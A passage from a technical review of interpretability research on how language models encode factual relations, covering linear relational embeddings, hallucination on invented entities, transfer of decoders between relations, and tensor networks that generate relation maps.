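A quick test would show how much of the failure on fathers comes from the number of possible answers. Researchers could compare the score the existing map gives the correct father with the score it gives another father chosen at random from the dataset. If the correct father usually scored higher, the map would contain the relevant information, and the main obstacle would be the number of possible answers. If the map did no better than chance, it would not be extracting the fact at all. Training a probe on the same people would then show whether any linear map can extract it.

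Separating frequency from salience requires control over the training text, which researchers could get by training small models on text about invented people and varying each factor independently. Ravfogel and colleagues have already trained a small model on sentences that state known facts, so this kind of experiment is practical. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone mattered.

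| Change to the training text | Frequency | Salience | Object range |
|---|---|---|---|
| State every fact about each person ten times as often | Better map | Little change | No change |
| Add many sentences about each person's other facts | No change | Worse map | No change |
| Give each person a different instrument instead of one of six | No change | No change | Worse map |

In the last row, "frequency" means how often the person and the instrument appear together, which would stay the same. Each instrument would appear less often overall, so a further version of the experiment would need to add sentences that mention the instruments without the people. The researchers would also need to check that the models had learned the facts equally well, and fit both an LRE and a trained probe to each model. If only the LRE got worse, the change would have made Jacobians a worse approximation of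 the model, but the facts would still be linearly readable.

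## What happens when the model itself does not know the entity?

In most of the tests so far, the entities were new to the probe but familiar to the model. If the model has never encountered a name, it has no stored fact for a probe to find. An affine map still returns an answer, because *Ws* + *b* is defined for any vector *s*. Language models also often answer questions about entities they don't know. The main study of this behaviour, *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, found that models make up answers more often for relations that an affine map fits well.

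### Questions about invented entities

The researchers built a benchmark called SyntHal from 15 of the factual relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues. For each relation, they made up 200 names by combining parts from fixed lists and put them into questions such as "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" and "Who is the CEO of Dalete Systems?". A model should decline these questions because they have no right answer, but models gave answers such as "United States" for Tedoso Hall and "Golan Vekstein" for the CEO. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each response as a refusal or a hallucination. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, even a hedged one. The labels matched human judgement on all 200 responses the researchers checked.

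A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata flagged only 5 of the 3,000 questions, all about superheroes, as possibly having a real subject. The models may still have learned associations with some of the names, because many real people share ordinary ones such as Emily Brown. The researchers left out the native-language relation because they would have had to assign languages to invented people.

The results are probably also relevant to obscure real entities, because *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent concepts, found that models behave much the same on these concepts as on rare real ones.

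### How well linearity predicts made-up answers

The researchers measured linearity on real entities, using the original dataset. For each relation, they fitted an affine map to 75% of the subject-object pairs and tested it on the rest. Their *s* is the average hidden state over all the tokens of the subject's name at a middle layer, and *o* is the average over the object's tokens at a late layer. The score is the gain in cosine similarity from applying the map:

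Δcos = mean of [cos(*Ws* + *b*, *o*) − cos(*s*, *o*)]

If a subject's vector has a cosine of 0.1 with its object's vector and the map raises this to 0.8, the gain is 0.7. In the paper's examples, the score is 0.94 for the country of a landmark, 0.92 for the constellation of a star and 0.62 for the CEO of a company.

They then compared each relation's score with the share of its 200 invented subjects for which the model made up an answer. The table shows the results for four models trained to follow instructions, with and without an instruction to answer in one short phrase.

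| Model | Made-up answers, with instruction | Correlation with Δcos | Made-up answers, without instruction | Correlation with Δcos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 64% | 0.66 | 38% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 0.58 | 0.1% | −0.12 |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 0.84 | 27% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87% | 0.60 | 27% | 0.66 |

Without the instruction, Llama made up too few answers for its correlation to mean much. In the main test, which included the instruction, the correlation was positive for all four models and stayed positive when the researchers left out any one relation. It was also 0.90 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for a Mistral model with 123 billion, a much larger model than most in this literature. But each correlation uses only 15 relations, so the estimates are imprecise. For Gemma, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.95. An earlier version of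 the study, by Lu, Liu and Schütze (2026), used six relations and reported correlations of 0.78 to 0.82, a narrower range than in the larger test.

The wording of the prompt affected the number of made-up answers more than these correlations might suggest. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if they did not know, Mistral's rate of made-up answers fell to 4% and the others' to zero or nearly zero. The models can decline these questions, at least when the prompt tells them to. The test used only invented subjects, so it does not show whether the same prompt would also stop the models from answering questions about real ones.

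### Why a linear relation might lead to an answer

The researchers' explanation is that a linear relation gives the model a general procedure for turning any subject into an object of the right kind. For Tedoso Hall, the procedure produces a country even though the model has no information about the building. Having a plausible answer readily available may make the gap in the model's knowledge harder to detect. For relations without such a procedure, the model depends more on what it has stored about the subject. If it has stored nothing, no answer comes up easily and the model is more likely to refuse.

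The researchers found some support for this in 13,960 answers about real entities that did not match the dataset. They judged whether each answer was plausible for the relation, as "France" is for a question about a country. About 81% were plausible, and the share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. When the models did answer, they were also right more often on linear relations. Linear structure could therefore help a model answer correctly about entities it knows, but also lead it to give plausible wrong answers about unfamiliar ones.

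The plausibility result is weaker than it looks, because an invented person does not count as a plausible answer. One model named Yehudi Menuhin's father as Salomon Menuhin, which counted as implausible because no publicly known person has that name. This measure favours relations with few possible answers, since a model can easily invent a person's name but is unlikely to invent a continent. Golan Vekstein is also a problem for the explanation itself. The model produced this name for a relation with one of the lower linearity scores, so a model evidently does not need a good linear map to make up an answer.

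Other work points to a mechanism that depends on the entity instead of the relation. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the hidden states of two Gemma 2 models, at the last token of a name, that distinguish known from unknown entities. The same directions worked for basketball players, films, cities and songs. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question, while strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about the entity.

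This mechanism is compatible with an effect of linearity, but it cannot by itself explain differences between relations with the same kind of subject. Seven of the SyntHal relations are about people. If only name recognition mattered, a model should decline questions about an invented person's father as often as questions about that person's sport.

### Default answers as a simpler explanation

A model could also place Tedoso Hall in the United States without applying any procedure to the name, because that is a common answer to questions about buildings. Relations with a few common answers are easy to guess this way and also tend to get high linearity scores, so ease of guessing and linearity scores could be correlated without either causing the other.

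Δcos makes this a serious possibility because it compares the map with the unchanged subject vector, not with a constant answer. If the vectors for country names are similar to one another, a map that ignores the subject and always returns their average will be close to the right one every time, and will get a large gain on this score. The researchers also tried a map with no fitted matrix, which adds the same vector to every subject. Its scores predicted made-up answers about as well as those of the full map, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.81. Much of the predictive power may therefore come from how closely a relation's objects cluster, not from anything the matrix extracts from individual subjects.

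The researchers tested for this confound by adding measures of the answer range to a regression across all 60 combinations of model and relation. One measure is the effective number of objects, which gives less weight to rare answers. With two possible answers, it is 2 if they are equally common and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90% of cases.

| Measure of the answer range | Variance explained without Δcos | Variance explained with Δcos | *p*-value for Δcos |
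|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common object | 52% | 65% | 0.00001 |
| Number of different objects (log) | 58% | 65% | 0.02 |
| Effective number of objects (log) | 61% | 65% | 0.09 |

The percentages are adjusted for the number of predictors and include average differences between the models. Linearity adds clearly to the share of the most common object, but its addition to the effective number of objects is small and not statistically significant. Even the middle row may overstate the evidence, because the regression treats the four models' results for a relation as separate observations. The researchers acknowledge that their controls do not fully separate the two explanations.

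Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence for default answers in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classed a wrong answer as unassociated with the subject if the change was no larger than the average for correct answers. By this test, 84% of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers were unassociated. When subjects were split into three groups by popularity, such answers made up 94% of all responses for the least popular group and 34% for the most popular. The cut-off is generous, since many correct answers must also fall below it. Still, the results suggest that a model's answers about obscure entities usually depend less on the name than its correct answers do.

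The SyntHal paper warns that the faithfulness score is also inflated when the model and the affine map share a default answer. On real entities whose facts the models knew, the paper's affine maps matched the models' answers 53% to 56% of the time, while always giving the model's most common answer matched about 20% of the time. A shared default therefore does not explain most of the agreement.

No such comparison exists for the invented entities, where the risk is greater. The usual filter keeps only correct answers, so it cannot help with questions about invented entities, which have no correct answers.

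The researchers did not apply their maps to the hidden states of the invented subjects, so the most informative test has not been done. If the model uses a linear procedure, the map should predict which buildings the model places in the United States. The map should do no better than giving the same answer every time if the model is using a default.

### When a name brings up someone else

The model may also associate an obscure name with a better-known entity, which Rohweder and colleagues call reference competition. Their dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but when they applied the entity lens to his name in OLMo-3-7B, the top-ranked token was "whistlebl". They concluded that the model associates the name mainly with Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for its work on digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust",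 which they traced to the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control.

In these cases the last part of the name seems to outweigh the rest. However, the evidence is a few top-ranked tokens, and the tokens for Sobel could reflect general associations with the surname rather than one particular rabbi. It is also unclear how common the problem is, though *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) compiled about 12,000 human names that a model could confuse with something other than a person, so there are at least many names for which it could occur.

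A probe cannot correct such a mistake because it starts from the vector the model has already computed. Suppose the vector for "Barry Sobel" mostly represents a rabbi, and an occupation map returns "rabbi". The map has read the vector correctly, but the answer is wrong for the actor. If the model also answers "rabbi", the map counts as faithful. But if the examples in the prompt are all actors, the model may answer "actor", and the map then counts as unfaithful.

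Hernandez and colleagues keep only facts that the model answers correctly, which would exclude most cases of the first kind. Rohweder and colleagues compare the map's output with the model's answer even when that answer is false, so both kinds can affect their scores. They give mistaken identity as one reason for the entity lens's weak results within relations, such as its correlation of −0.39 with the LRE for occupation. They recommend checking which entity a model associates with each name, but did not test a way to do this. One simple check would be to ask the model who the person is, then see whether the map's output changes when the prompt says "the actor Barry Sobel".

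### Reading a probe's output for an unknown entity

An affine map produces an output for any subject, including one the model does not know. In the SyntHal study, the regression maps send the average training subject exactly to the average of the training objects. If an unfamiliar name's vector contains little specific information, the output may therefore be close to that average, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

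If a map's output varies across unknown names and predicts the model's answers better than a constant does, the map is using information from the names. This could help researchers study how a model guesses. It would not show that the model has learned anything about the entities, since spelling or a resemblance to a known name could produce the same result. Nor would it show whether the model will answer or decline, which depends strongly on the prompt.

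The familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found could help to identify some guesses, but not errors about entities the model knows well. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is drawing on a real association between him and the city. Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states behind such errors largely overlap with those behind correct answers. On Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting false answers scored 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on errors not based on such an association. The same problem could arise when the model mistakes one entity for another, because it may know the other entity well.

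An LRE can produce a strange output even when the model knows the fact. When Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries, the model knew every capital, but the LRE returned the country's own name for some of the less familiar countries, including Kazakhstan and Tanzania.

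## Does the map for one relation work for another?

A map fitted to one relation often works for another if both have the same kind of answer. For example, a map fitted to languages and the countries where people speak them can also find the country of a landmark. Christ and colleagues, who carried out the main study of this question, concluded that such maps read broad properties rather than specific relations. Rohweder and colleagues later swapped parts between maps, and their results suggest that the constant in each map strongly affects what kind of answer it returns.

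### Cross-evaluation

Christ and colleagues take the map for each relation and apply it, without any changes, to the subjects of every other relation. They collect the scores in a matrix:

*F*(*j*, *l*) = share of relation *l*'s subjects for which the map for relation *j* gives the correct object

Each row represents one map, and each column represents one relation's subjects. On the diagonal, where *j* and *l* are the same, the researchers test each map on its own relation. For the cell in the language row and the landmark column, they give the language map the vector for a landmark, such as the Colosseum, and check whether the map's top token matches "Italy". The cell in the landmark row and the language column tests whether the landmark map finds the country for a language such as Italian. With 47 relations, there are 2,162 cells off the diagonal.

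A prediction is scored as correct if it matches the first token of the true object, whether or not the model itself would give that answer. A low score can therefore mean that the model doesn't know the facts. For example, the maps for the inside and outside colours of fruit scored only about 0.3 on their own relations and about the same on each other's. When Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J eight fruits as examples and asked about the rest, it named the right inside colour for about 10 of 28 fruits, which is not much better than the map, and the right outside colour for about 12 of 22.

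### Results on the original relations

On GPT-J and the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, most maps scored highest on their own relation, and most scores on other relations were low. This is some evidence that the maps are specific to their relations, because several of the relations share subjects. For example, the maps for a landmark's country and its continent receive the same vectors but have to return different facts.

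However, several scores off the diagonal were above 0.7. Similar meanings are an obvious explanation for some of these overlaps. For example, the maps for three relations, the gender that people associate with an occupation, a personal characteristic or a university degree, also worked for one another.

Other overlaps come from spelling. The map for the first letter of a word did well on superlatives. Christ and colleagues attribute this to many superlatives beginning with the same token as the adjective. A map that tends to repeat the word it receives could get "warmest" right from "warm" without encoding anything about superlatives.

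### A dataset with built-in overlaps

To study the overlaps more closely, Christ and colleagues built an extended dataset of 79 relations, many of them designed to share a property with others. Most of the new relations have between 20 and 40 subjects. They also reduced the number of subjects in some of the large relations from the original dataset, such as the country of a landmark, which went from 836 subjects to 128.

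They grouped relations by the property they expected them to share and checked whether each relation's map worked for the others in its group. When the maps work this way, the group appears as a block of high scores in the matrix. The table shows the results on GPT-J. The third column follows from the definitions of the relations.

| Expected property | Examples of relations | Same possible answers? | Result |
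|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Country of a landmark, country where people speak a language | Yes | One block |
| Year | Year of a coronation, year of a coup | Some | One block |
| Antonym | Opposite of an adjective, opposite of a noun | Mostly not | One block |
| Identity | Genus of a species, mathematician in the name of a theorem | No | One block |
| Gender | Gender associated with an occupation, gender of an author | Yes | Two blocks |
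| Age | Young of an animal, age at which a famous person died | No | No overlap |

"Identity" means that the map only has to copy part of the subject's name, as when it gives *Homo* as the genus of *Homo sapiens*. The maps in this group work for one another's relations, although chips, species and theorems are otherwise unrelated.

The scores were zero between groups with no common property. Christ and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B and found a clear block structure in both.

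The gender group split into two blocks, which the researchers had not expected. The first contained the maps for occupations, characteristics and university degrees. Each map in this block scored about 0.65 on every relation in the block, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted to them. The second block contained the maps for the gender of named people, such as authors, scientists, athletes and actors.

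The maps for the age relations had nothing in common. This is less surprising given how different the answers are. The young of a sheep is a lamb, an intern is young, and the age at which someone died is a number. People can see a common theme in these facts, but the steps that lead to the answers also differ.

### The property-extractor hypothesis

Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps are property extractors, which read a coarse property from an entity's vector whatever relation they were fitted to. *Our work on how LLMs store relations selected as NeurIPS Spotlight paper*, an announcement from the Rényi Institute in Budapest, where most of them work, gives the example of asking which country a language is spoken in and which country a landmark is in. The answer to both questions is the "country of X". On this view, the language map reads a country from the vector of any entity strongly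 linked to one, and contains nothing about speaking.

The researchers also use this hypothesis to explain why a system that generates maps for held-out relations succeeds only on relations close to its training relations (see the next section).

Testing the hypothesis requires knowing what a map specific to its relation would do on other relations, where it would not necessarily fail. Suppose a map is specific to the relation between a city and its country, and researchers apply it to the Colosseum. The Colosseum is not a city, so there is no separate correct answer for a specific map to output, and "Italy" is the natural output under either hypothesis.

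The hypotheses make different predictions when one subject has two answers of the same kind. Suppose Nora Feld, the invented cellist from the first section, was born in Hungary and is now a citizen of Canada. If each map is specific to its relation, the country-of-birth map should return "Hungary" and the citizenship map should return "Canada". If both maps just extract her country, they should return the same one, presumably the one the model associates with her more strongly.

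The country relations in the extended dataset don't test whether the maps confuse two relations that hold for the same subject. Their subjects include landmarks, languages, cities and foods, and each of these usually has only one country. The country block does show that a map can generalise to a new kind of subject.

Even where relations share subjects, a high score off the diagonal can be misleading. The relations for a country's capital and its largest city have 18 countries in common, and in nine of them the capital is also the largest city. A map that captured the capital relation perfectly, and nothing else, would therefore give the right largest city for 50% of these countries.

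The year relations come closer to the right test because they include both the year a war started and the year it ended. But if the first token of a year identifies only the decade, as it does for OLMo-3-7B, a map that returned 1914 for the start of the First World War would also get credit for its end in 1918. A test on complete years would show whether the maps for the two relations give different answers.

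The hypothesis would also be circular if a "property" were defined as whatever interchangeable maps have in common, because no result could contradict it. Christ and colleagues partly avoid this because they chose their groups before seeing the matrix. The country, year, antonym and identity groups formed blocks as expected, the gender group did so only in part, and the age group did not.

### Could shared answers alone produce the blocks?

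The maps might also work for one another because their constant terms favour the same common answers. Each map could then do fairly well on the other's subjects without using any information from the subjects' vectors.

This is a serious possibility for gender, which has only two answers in the dataset, "woman" and "man". If 20 of the 30 characteristics in the dataset had the same answer, always giving that answer would score 0.67, slightly more than the maps did. With only 30 characteristics, a score of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.82.

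The explanation is less plausible for countries. There are many of them, so one answer will usually be right for only a few subjects, and the most common answer may differ between relations. Still, Christ and colleagues don't report what the constants alone would score in each cell, so it is uncertain how much of each block depends on the subjects.

The groups provide some indirect evidence. Shared answers cannot explain the antonym block, because the opposite of a noun is rarely also the opposite of an adjective, and they cannot explain the identity block either. The antonym maps seem to share the operation of finding an opposite, and the identity maps that of copying a name. It is hard to call either operation a property of the subject in the sense that being in France is a property of the Eiffel Tower. One could equally say that the antonym maps encode a single relation, "is the opposite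 of", which the dataset divides by part of speech.

Constants also don't easily explain the split in the gender group. All eight relations in the group have the same two answers, so maps that ignored their subjects should have formed one block, unless the maps for occupations and similar subjects favoured one gender and the maps for named people favoured the other. More likely, the model represents the gender of an actor differently from the gender people associate with nursing. If so, the maps depend on the kind of subject as well as on the property.

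The two effects could also combine. Suppose the constant in a country map makes every country name more probable, and the subject term makes everything the model associates with the subject more probable. For the Colosseum, those associations might include "Rome", "gladiators" and "Italy". Only "Italy" would be made more probable by both, so it would become the top answer. Such a map would need neither a specific relation nor a dedicated way of reading countries, and researchers could swap its constant or subject term with those of other maps.

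### Swapping parts between maps

Rohweder and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3-7B by combining the anchor from one relation with the subject term from another. The subject term is β*Ws*, and the anchor in this experiment is the whole constant *b*. To test the capital relation, for example, the researchers keep *b* from the capital map and replace *W* with the matrix from the largest-city map:

β*W*(largest city) *s* + *b*(capital)

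This hybrid should still return the capital if the anchor determines the relation, and the largest city if the matrix does.

The two outcomes differ only for countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The researchers found 31 such countries, nine in the original dataset and 22 in a list on Wikipedia. They kept 22 of the 31, those for which the model answered both questions correctly. For each of the countries they excluded, the model gave the same city for both questions.

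Australia is one of the 22. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the subject term adds 3.0 to the score of "Sydney" and 2.8 to the score of "Canberra" with either matrix. If the capital anchor adds 1.0 to "Canberra" and nothing to "Sydney", the result is "Canberra", by 3.8 to 3.0. The capital anchor is an average over the test countries other than Australia, so it would have to favour capitals in general to have this effect.

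The researchers also swapped parts between the maps for an athlete's sport and playing position, using 24 athletes. They tried subject terms from two prompts that have little to do with either relation, one about a country's currency and the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", which they also use for the entity lens. The table shows how often each combination returned the correct object for the anchor's relation.

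| Subject term | Capital (22) | Largest city (22) | Position (24) | Sport (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the same relation (the complete LRE) | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| From the other relation in the pair | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| From the currency prompt | 6 | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| From the neutral prompt | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| From the neutral prompt, for a different subject | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
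| None (anchor alone) | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

The capital anchor still produced 12 of the 22 capitals when combined with the largest-city subject term, as many as with its own. The complete LRE had also produced eleven of these. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct largest cities from 12 to 8. Swapping subject terms made almost no difference for the athletes.

### Where the relation sits in the map

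Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the anchor captures the relation. The evidence is strong for the athletes. With the subject term from the sport relation, the sport anchor gave the right sport for 22 of the 24 athletes, and the position anchor gave the right position for 21. So for at least 19 athletes, changing only the anchor changed the answer from the right sport to the right position. With the subject term from the position relation, the same was true for at least 16.

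However, an anchor could have this effect just by favouring one kind of word, such as names of positions over names of sports. The countries are a stricter test because both answers are cities, but here the evidence is much weaker. If each country's vector favoured one city so strongly that the anchor made no difference, the capital map would be right only where that city is the capital, and the largest-city map only where it is the largest city. Each country could then count towards only one score, so the two scores could add up to at most 22. With the largest-city subject term, each anchor was right for 12 countries, which makes 24, so the anchor must have changed the answer for at least two countries. It may have changed as many as 12, but the published totals don't settle this. With the capital subject term, the scores add up to 20, so the anchor may not have switched any country from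 its capital to its largest city.

The scores of zero for the anchor alone do not show what the anchor contributes, because without a subject term the output is almost the same for every country, and a city can be the capital of only one.

The subject term also seems to depend somewhat on the question, since the one from the currency prompt gave 6 capitals and the one from the largest-city prompt gave 12. A prompt about a country's largest city may bring out its cities in general more than a prompt about its currency does. If so, the matrix would select a broad class of information and the anchor would narrow it down. But this reading depends on a difference of six countries. For the athletes' sports, the neutral prompt worked about as well as the complete LRE, which makes sense because athletes are usually known for their sport.

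The results do not depend much on which subjects the researchers used to compute the anchors. They drew 500 new anchors, each from eight countries or athletes outside the test set. For all four relations, replacing the anchor's own subject term with the one from the other relation in the pair lowered the average number of correct answers by between 1 and 2. Results with the neutral subject term varied more. For playing positions, it gave between 7 and 20 correct answers, depending on the anchor. Anchors computed from more soccer players tended to give fewer correct positions. The researchers suggest that these anchors are biased towards soccer positions, which would mean that an anchor contains typical answers as well as a relation.

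The experiment has other limits. It covers only two pairs of relations, and the complete LRE was right for just 12 of the 22 countries before any swap. The researchers chose β = 3 after an earlier analysis that included the same athletes and seven of the same countries. Mothers and fathers would have been the best test, since the two relations share 748 people and the answer to both is a person's name. But the LREs for these relations almost never return the right name, so there are too few correct answers to test whether a swap preserves them. For the same reason, the researchers couldn't test the currency relation itself, where the complete LRE was right for only 1 of 10 countries.

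The anchor can't be the only part of a map that encodes its relation, because Xia and Kalita found that the matrix alone is almost enough for relations between word forms. Without an anchor, only the matrix can determine whether the output is a plural or some other form of the word. The difference may be that a plural is a modified version of the word, while a capital is one of many things that the model associates with a country. The antonym and identity blocks fit this explanation, since their maps also seem to share an operation on the subject.

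### Do the two findings agree?

The two studies agree that the part of a map that reads the subject often isn't tied to one relation. Christ and colleagues found that whole maps carry over between relations with the same kind of answer, and Rohweder and colleagues found that subject terms carry over even between an athlete's sport and position. The athlete results also suggest why maps for two relations whose answers are countries might work for one another. If anchors mainly determine the kind of answer, the two relations should have similar anchors, so it should matter little which map is used.

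Christ and colleagues write that the maps "do not encode distinct relations", whereas Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the anchor captures the relation. If so, a complete map is more specific than Christ and colleagues suggest, and the maps for capitals and largest cities should give different answers for the same country. The published totals prove this for only two countries, so the maps could still be nearly as coarse as Christ and colleagues suggest. The two studies also used different models, and Rohweder and colleagues tested only LREs.

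Researchers could settle this with a fairly simple experiment on people whose country of birth differs from their country of citizenship. They would fit a map for each relation, apply both maps to the same new people, and record for each person whether the maps return different countries and whether each country is correct. Repeating the test with the anchors swapped would show which part of the map causes any difference.

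## Can a decoder be generated for a relation that was never fitted?

Christ and colleagues built a system that takes a description of a relation and generates a map for it. The system generated accurate maps for new arithmetic relations, such as adding 6, after training on similar ones. For general facts, it succeeded only when its training data included a very similar relation. Generating a map is a stricter test than applying one relation's map to another relation, because the system has to produce the right map for each description.

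### From a description to a map

The system is a *tensor network*. A tensor is an array of numbers. A vector is a tensor of order 1, a matrix has order 2, and a stack of equally large matrices has order 3. Stacking the matrices for the 47 original relations in GPT-J gives an order-3 tensor of size 4,096 by 4,096 by 47. Christ and colleagues replace it with a much smaller order-3 tensor, called the core, and three matrices that connect the core to GPT-J's vectors.

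The description of a relation enters the network as a vector *v* of 4,096 numbers, which comes from the relation's name or prompt. The network then works as follows:

1. A matrix *P*ᵣ turns *v* into a short list of weights, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on.
2. The weights combine the small matrices stacked in the core, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, into one small matrix.
3. A matrix *P*ₛ shortens the subject representation to fit this small matrix, and a matrix *P*ₒ expands the result back to 4,096 numbers.
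4. GPT-J's decoder head turns the result into a token.

The full matrix for the relation is therefore

*W* = *P*ₒ (*c*₁*T*₁ + *c*₂*T*₂ + …) *P*ₛ, where *c* = *P*ᵣ*v*

Only the weights differ between relations. Appending a 1 to each subject vector adds a constant term to the same formula, which makes the map affine. Paccanaro and Hinton had suggested a similar design, in which a new relation would need only new weights. Their design would have learned those weights from triples of the new relation, whereas the tensor network predicts them from the description.

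For example, suppose the core contains two small matrices, one that extracts a country and one that extracts a gender. The relation between a landmark and its country has weights of 1 and 0. A new relation, between a food and its country, has a similar description and might get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which would probably work. A relation about birth years would also get some mixture of the two matrices, but no mixture returns a year.

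GPT-J stays fixed during training. The researchers adjust the core and the three matrices on all the training relations at once to make the first token of each true object more probable. They again score the maps against the true object.

### Storing 47 relations in under a million parameters

The network's *inner dimensions* are the lengths of the shortened subject vector, the list of weights and the unexpanded output. They determine how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the network has. Christ and colleagues tried inner dimensions of 100, 8 and 100, among other sizes. With these, the three connecting matrices have 4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) = 851,968 entries, and the core has 100 × 8 × 100 = 80,000.

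| Way of storing the 47 maps, without constants | Parameters | Maximum rank of each map |
|---|---|---|
| A full matrix for each relation | 788,529,152 | 4,096 |
| A separate rank-2 matrix for each relation | 770,048 | 2 |
| One tensor network of the size above | 931,968 | 100 |

A tensor network shares its connecting matrices across all relations, so it can give each relation a much higher rank (more independent directions) than separate matrices of similar total size can.

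Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than both the 47 full matrices and the separate low-rank matrices. The full matrices were LREs built from eight examples each, and their average score was 0.41. The comparison with them favours the networks, which trained on far more facts and seem to have been scored on those same facts. The comparison with the low-rank matrices is fairer because the researchers trained them in the same way as the networks. The networks' higher scores there suggest that the language model uses many of the same directions to read subjects and write answers for different relations.

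Near-duplicate relations are unlikely to explain this saving, because most of the 47 original maps don't work on each other's relations. But compression alone doesn't show that the network can handle new relations, because it could use the descriptions merely as labels for the relations in its training data. Christ and colleagues also tried passing the description through a small non-linear network first, but this consistently lowered the scores.

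### Leaving out whole relations

To test new relations, the researchers used their extended dataset of 79 relations, which they had designed to overlap. They held out 20 at random and trained a network with ten weights and about 3.4 million parameters on the other 59. They then gave it the descriptions of the 20 held-out relations and scored the maps it generated.

The generated maps beat the majority baseline on 15 of the 20 relations. On 12, they also beat an LRE built from examples of the relation itself. Christ and colleagues still regard this as a failure to generalise more widely, because they found that the network succeeded only where a held-out relation was so close to a training relation that their maps were effectively interchangeable. In those cases, the network only had to recognise from the description which kind of map to use.

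The design of the dataset makes such cases common. The country, year, antonym, identity and gender groups contain 34 relations, and many of the maps in these groups work for one another. A random selection of 20 test relations will include about nine of these relations on average, and other members of the same groups will almost always remain in the training set. The network could therefore get many of its 15 successes without generating a new kind of map.

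Beating the LRE is also less impressive than it sounds, because a map trained on more than a hundred landmarks may decode countries better than one built from eight foods. The researchers' formula for the LRE also omits the scaling factor β, and their average of 0.41 on the original relations is close to what Hernandez and colleagues got without scaling. The two studies score answers differently, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a scaled LRE might have been harder to beat.

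A better baseline, which the published test does not include, would be the best map from the training relations, applied unchanged to the held-out relation. If the generated map scored higher, the network would have done more than reuse an existing map. Researchers could also leave out an entire group of relations, such as every relation whose answer is a country, which the published test does not do either.

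The network's design helps to explain why distant relations are difficult. *P*ᵣ has 40,960 entries, but the 59 training descriptions can vary in at most 59 independent directions, and training on them provides no information about how to respond to any other direction. If a new relation differs from the training relations only in such directions, the network can respond only to its resemblance to the relations it was trained on. A more flexible network does not solve this problem by itself, and Christ and colleagues found that processing the description with extra non-linear layers gave no substantial improvement here either.

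### New arithmetic relations

The same method worked much better on arithmetic. The relations are operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", and the subjects and objects are whole numbers. One fact in the "plus 6" relation is that 13 becomes 19. The dataset has about 9,000 facts across 25 additions and 25 subtractions. The researchers again trained the network on three quarters of the relations and tested it on the rest.

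Over three runs with different random seeds, the average score was 0.992 on training relations and 0.96 on held-out ones. The held-out average had a standard deviation of 0.031 across runs and a best result of 0.991, which implies that the weakest run scored about 0.93.

To produce these results, the network must have generated maps that differ from all those in its training set. If it had copied a neighbouring map, such as a perfect one for "plus 5", it would score zero on "plus 6", because every answer would be one too low (for 13, it would give 18 instead of 19). A constant answer would almost always be wrong, because each number has a different result. First-token scoring does not explain the results either, since GPT-J's tokeniser represents every number in this range as one token.

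This is the strongest evidence in this literature that a system can generate a linear map for a relation outside its training data. But the test is narrow. The numbers in the held-out facts also appear in the training facts, so only the operation is new. Christ and colleagues also released multiplication and division relations but did not use them in the experiment.

The score also doesn't show that GPT-J does arithmetic in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave GPT-J all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it answered 80.5% correctly. The generated maps scored higher, but on a different and probably easier set of problems. The tensor network trains on true answers, so it may learn a more reliable way to do arithmetic with GPT-J's number vectors than the one GPT-J uses.

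### Why "plus 6" lies between known relations

The arithmetic network's better generalisation cannot come from having more training relations, since it had fewer than 40 and the other network had 59. The arithmetic dataset has more facts per relation, about 180 on average compared with about 50, which may have helped. Christ and colleagues argue instead that wider generalisation requires a dense sample of relations whose matrices also have a linear structure. The arithmetic dataset was meant to provide both, but they leave a full explanation of the gap to future work.

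The linear structure might come from how GPT-J represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the hidden state for a number contains a part that increases steadily with the number, along with positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. They call the combined shape a helix, like the thread of a screw.

The circle with a period of 10 works like the circle of digits in Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest task. On it, 13 shares a position with 3 and 23, and adding 6 moves it to the position shared by 9 and 19. On the circle with a period of 100, 9 and 19 have different positions. Adding 6 moves 13 by 21.6 degrees, from 46.8 to 68.4 degrees, which is the position of 19.

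Each rotation is a linear map. On a circle with period *T*, adding *b* means rotating by the angle θ = 360*b*/*T* degrees, and the matrix is

cos θ × (no rotation) + sin θ × (quarter turn)

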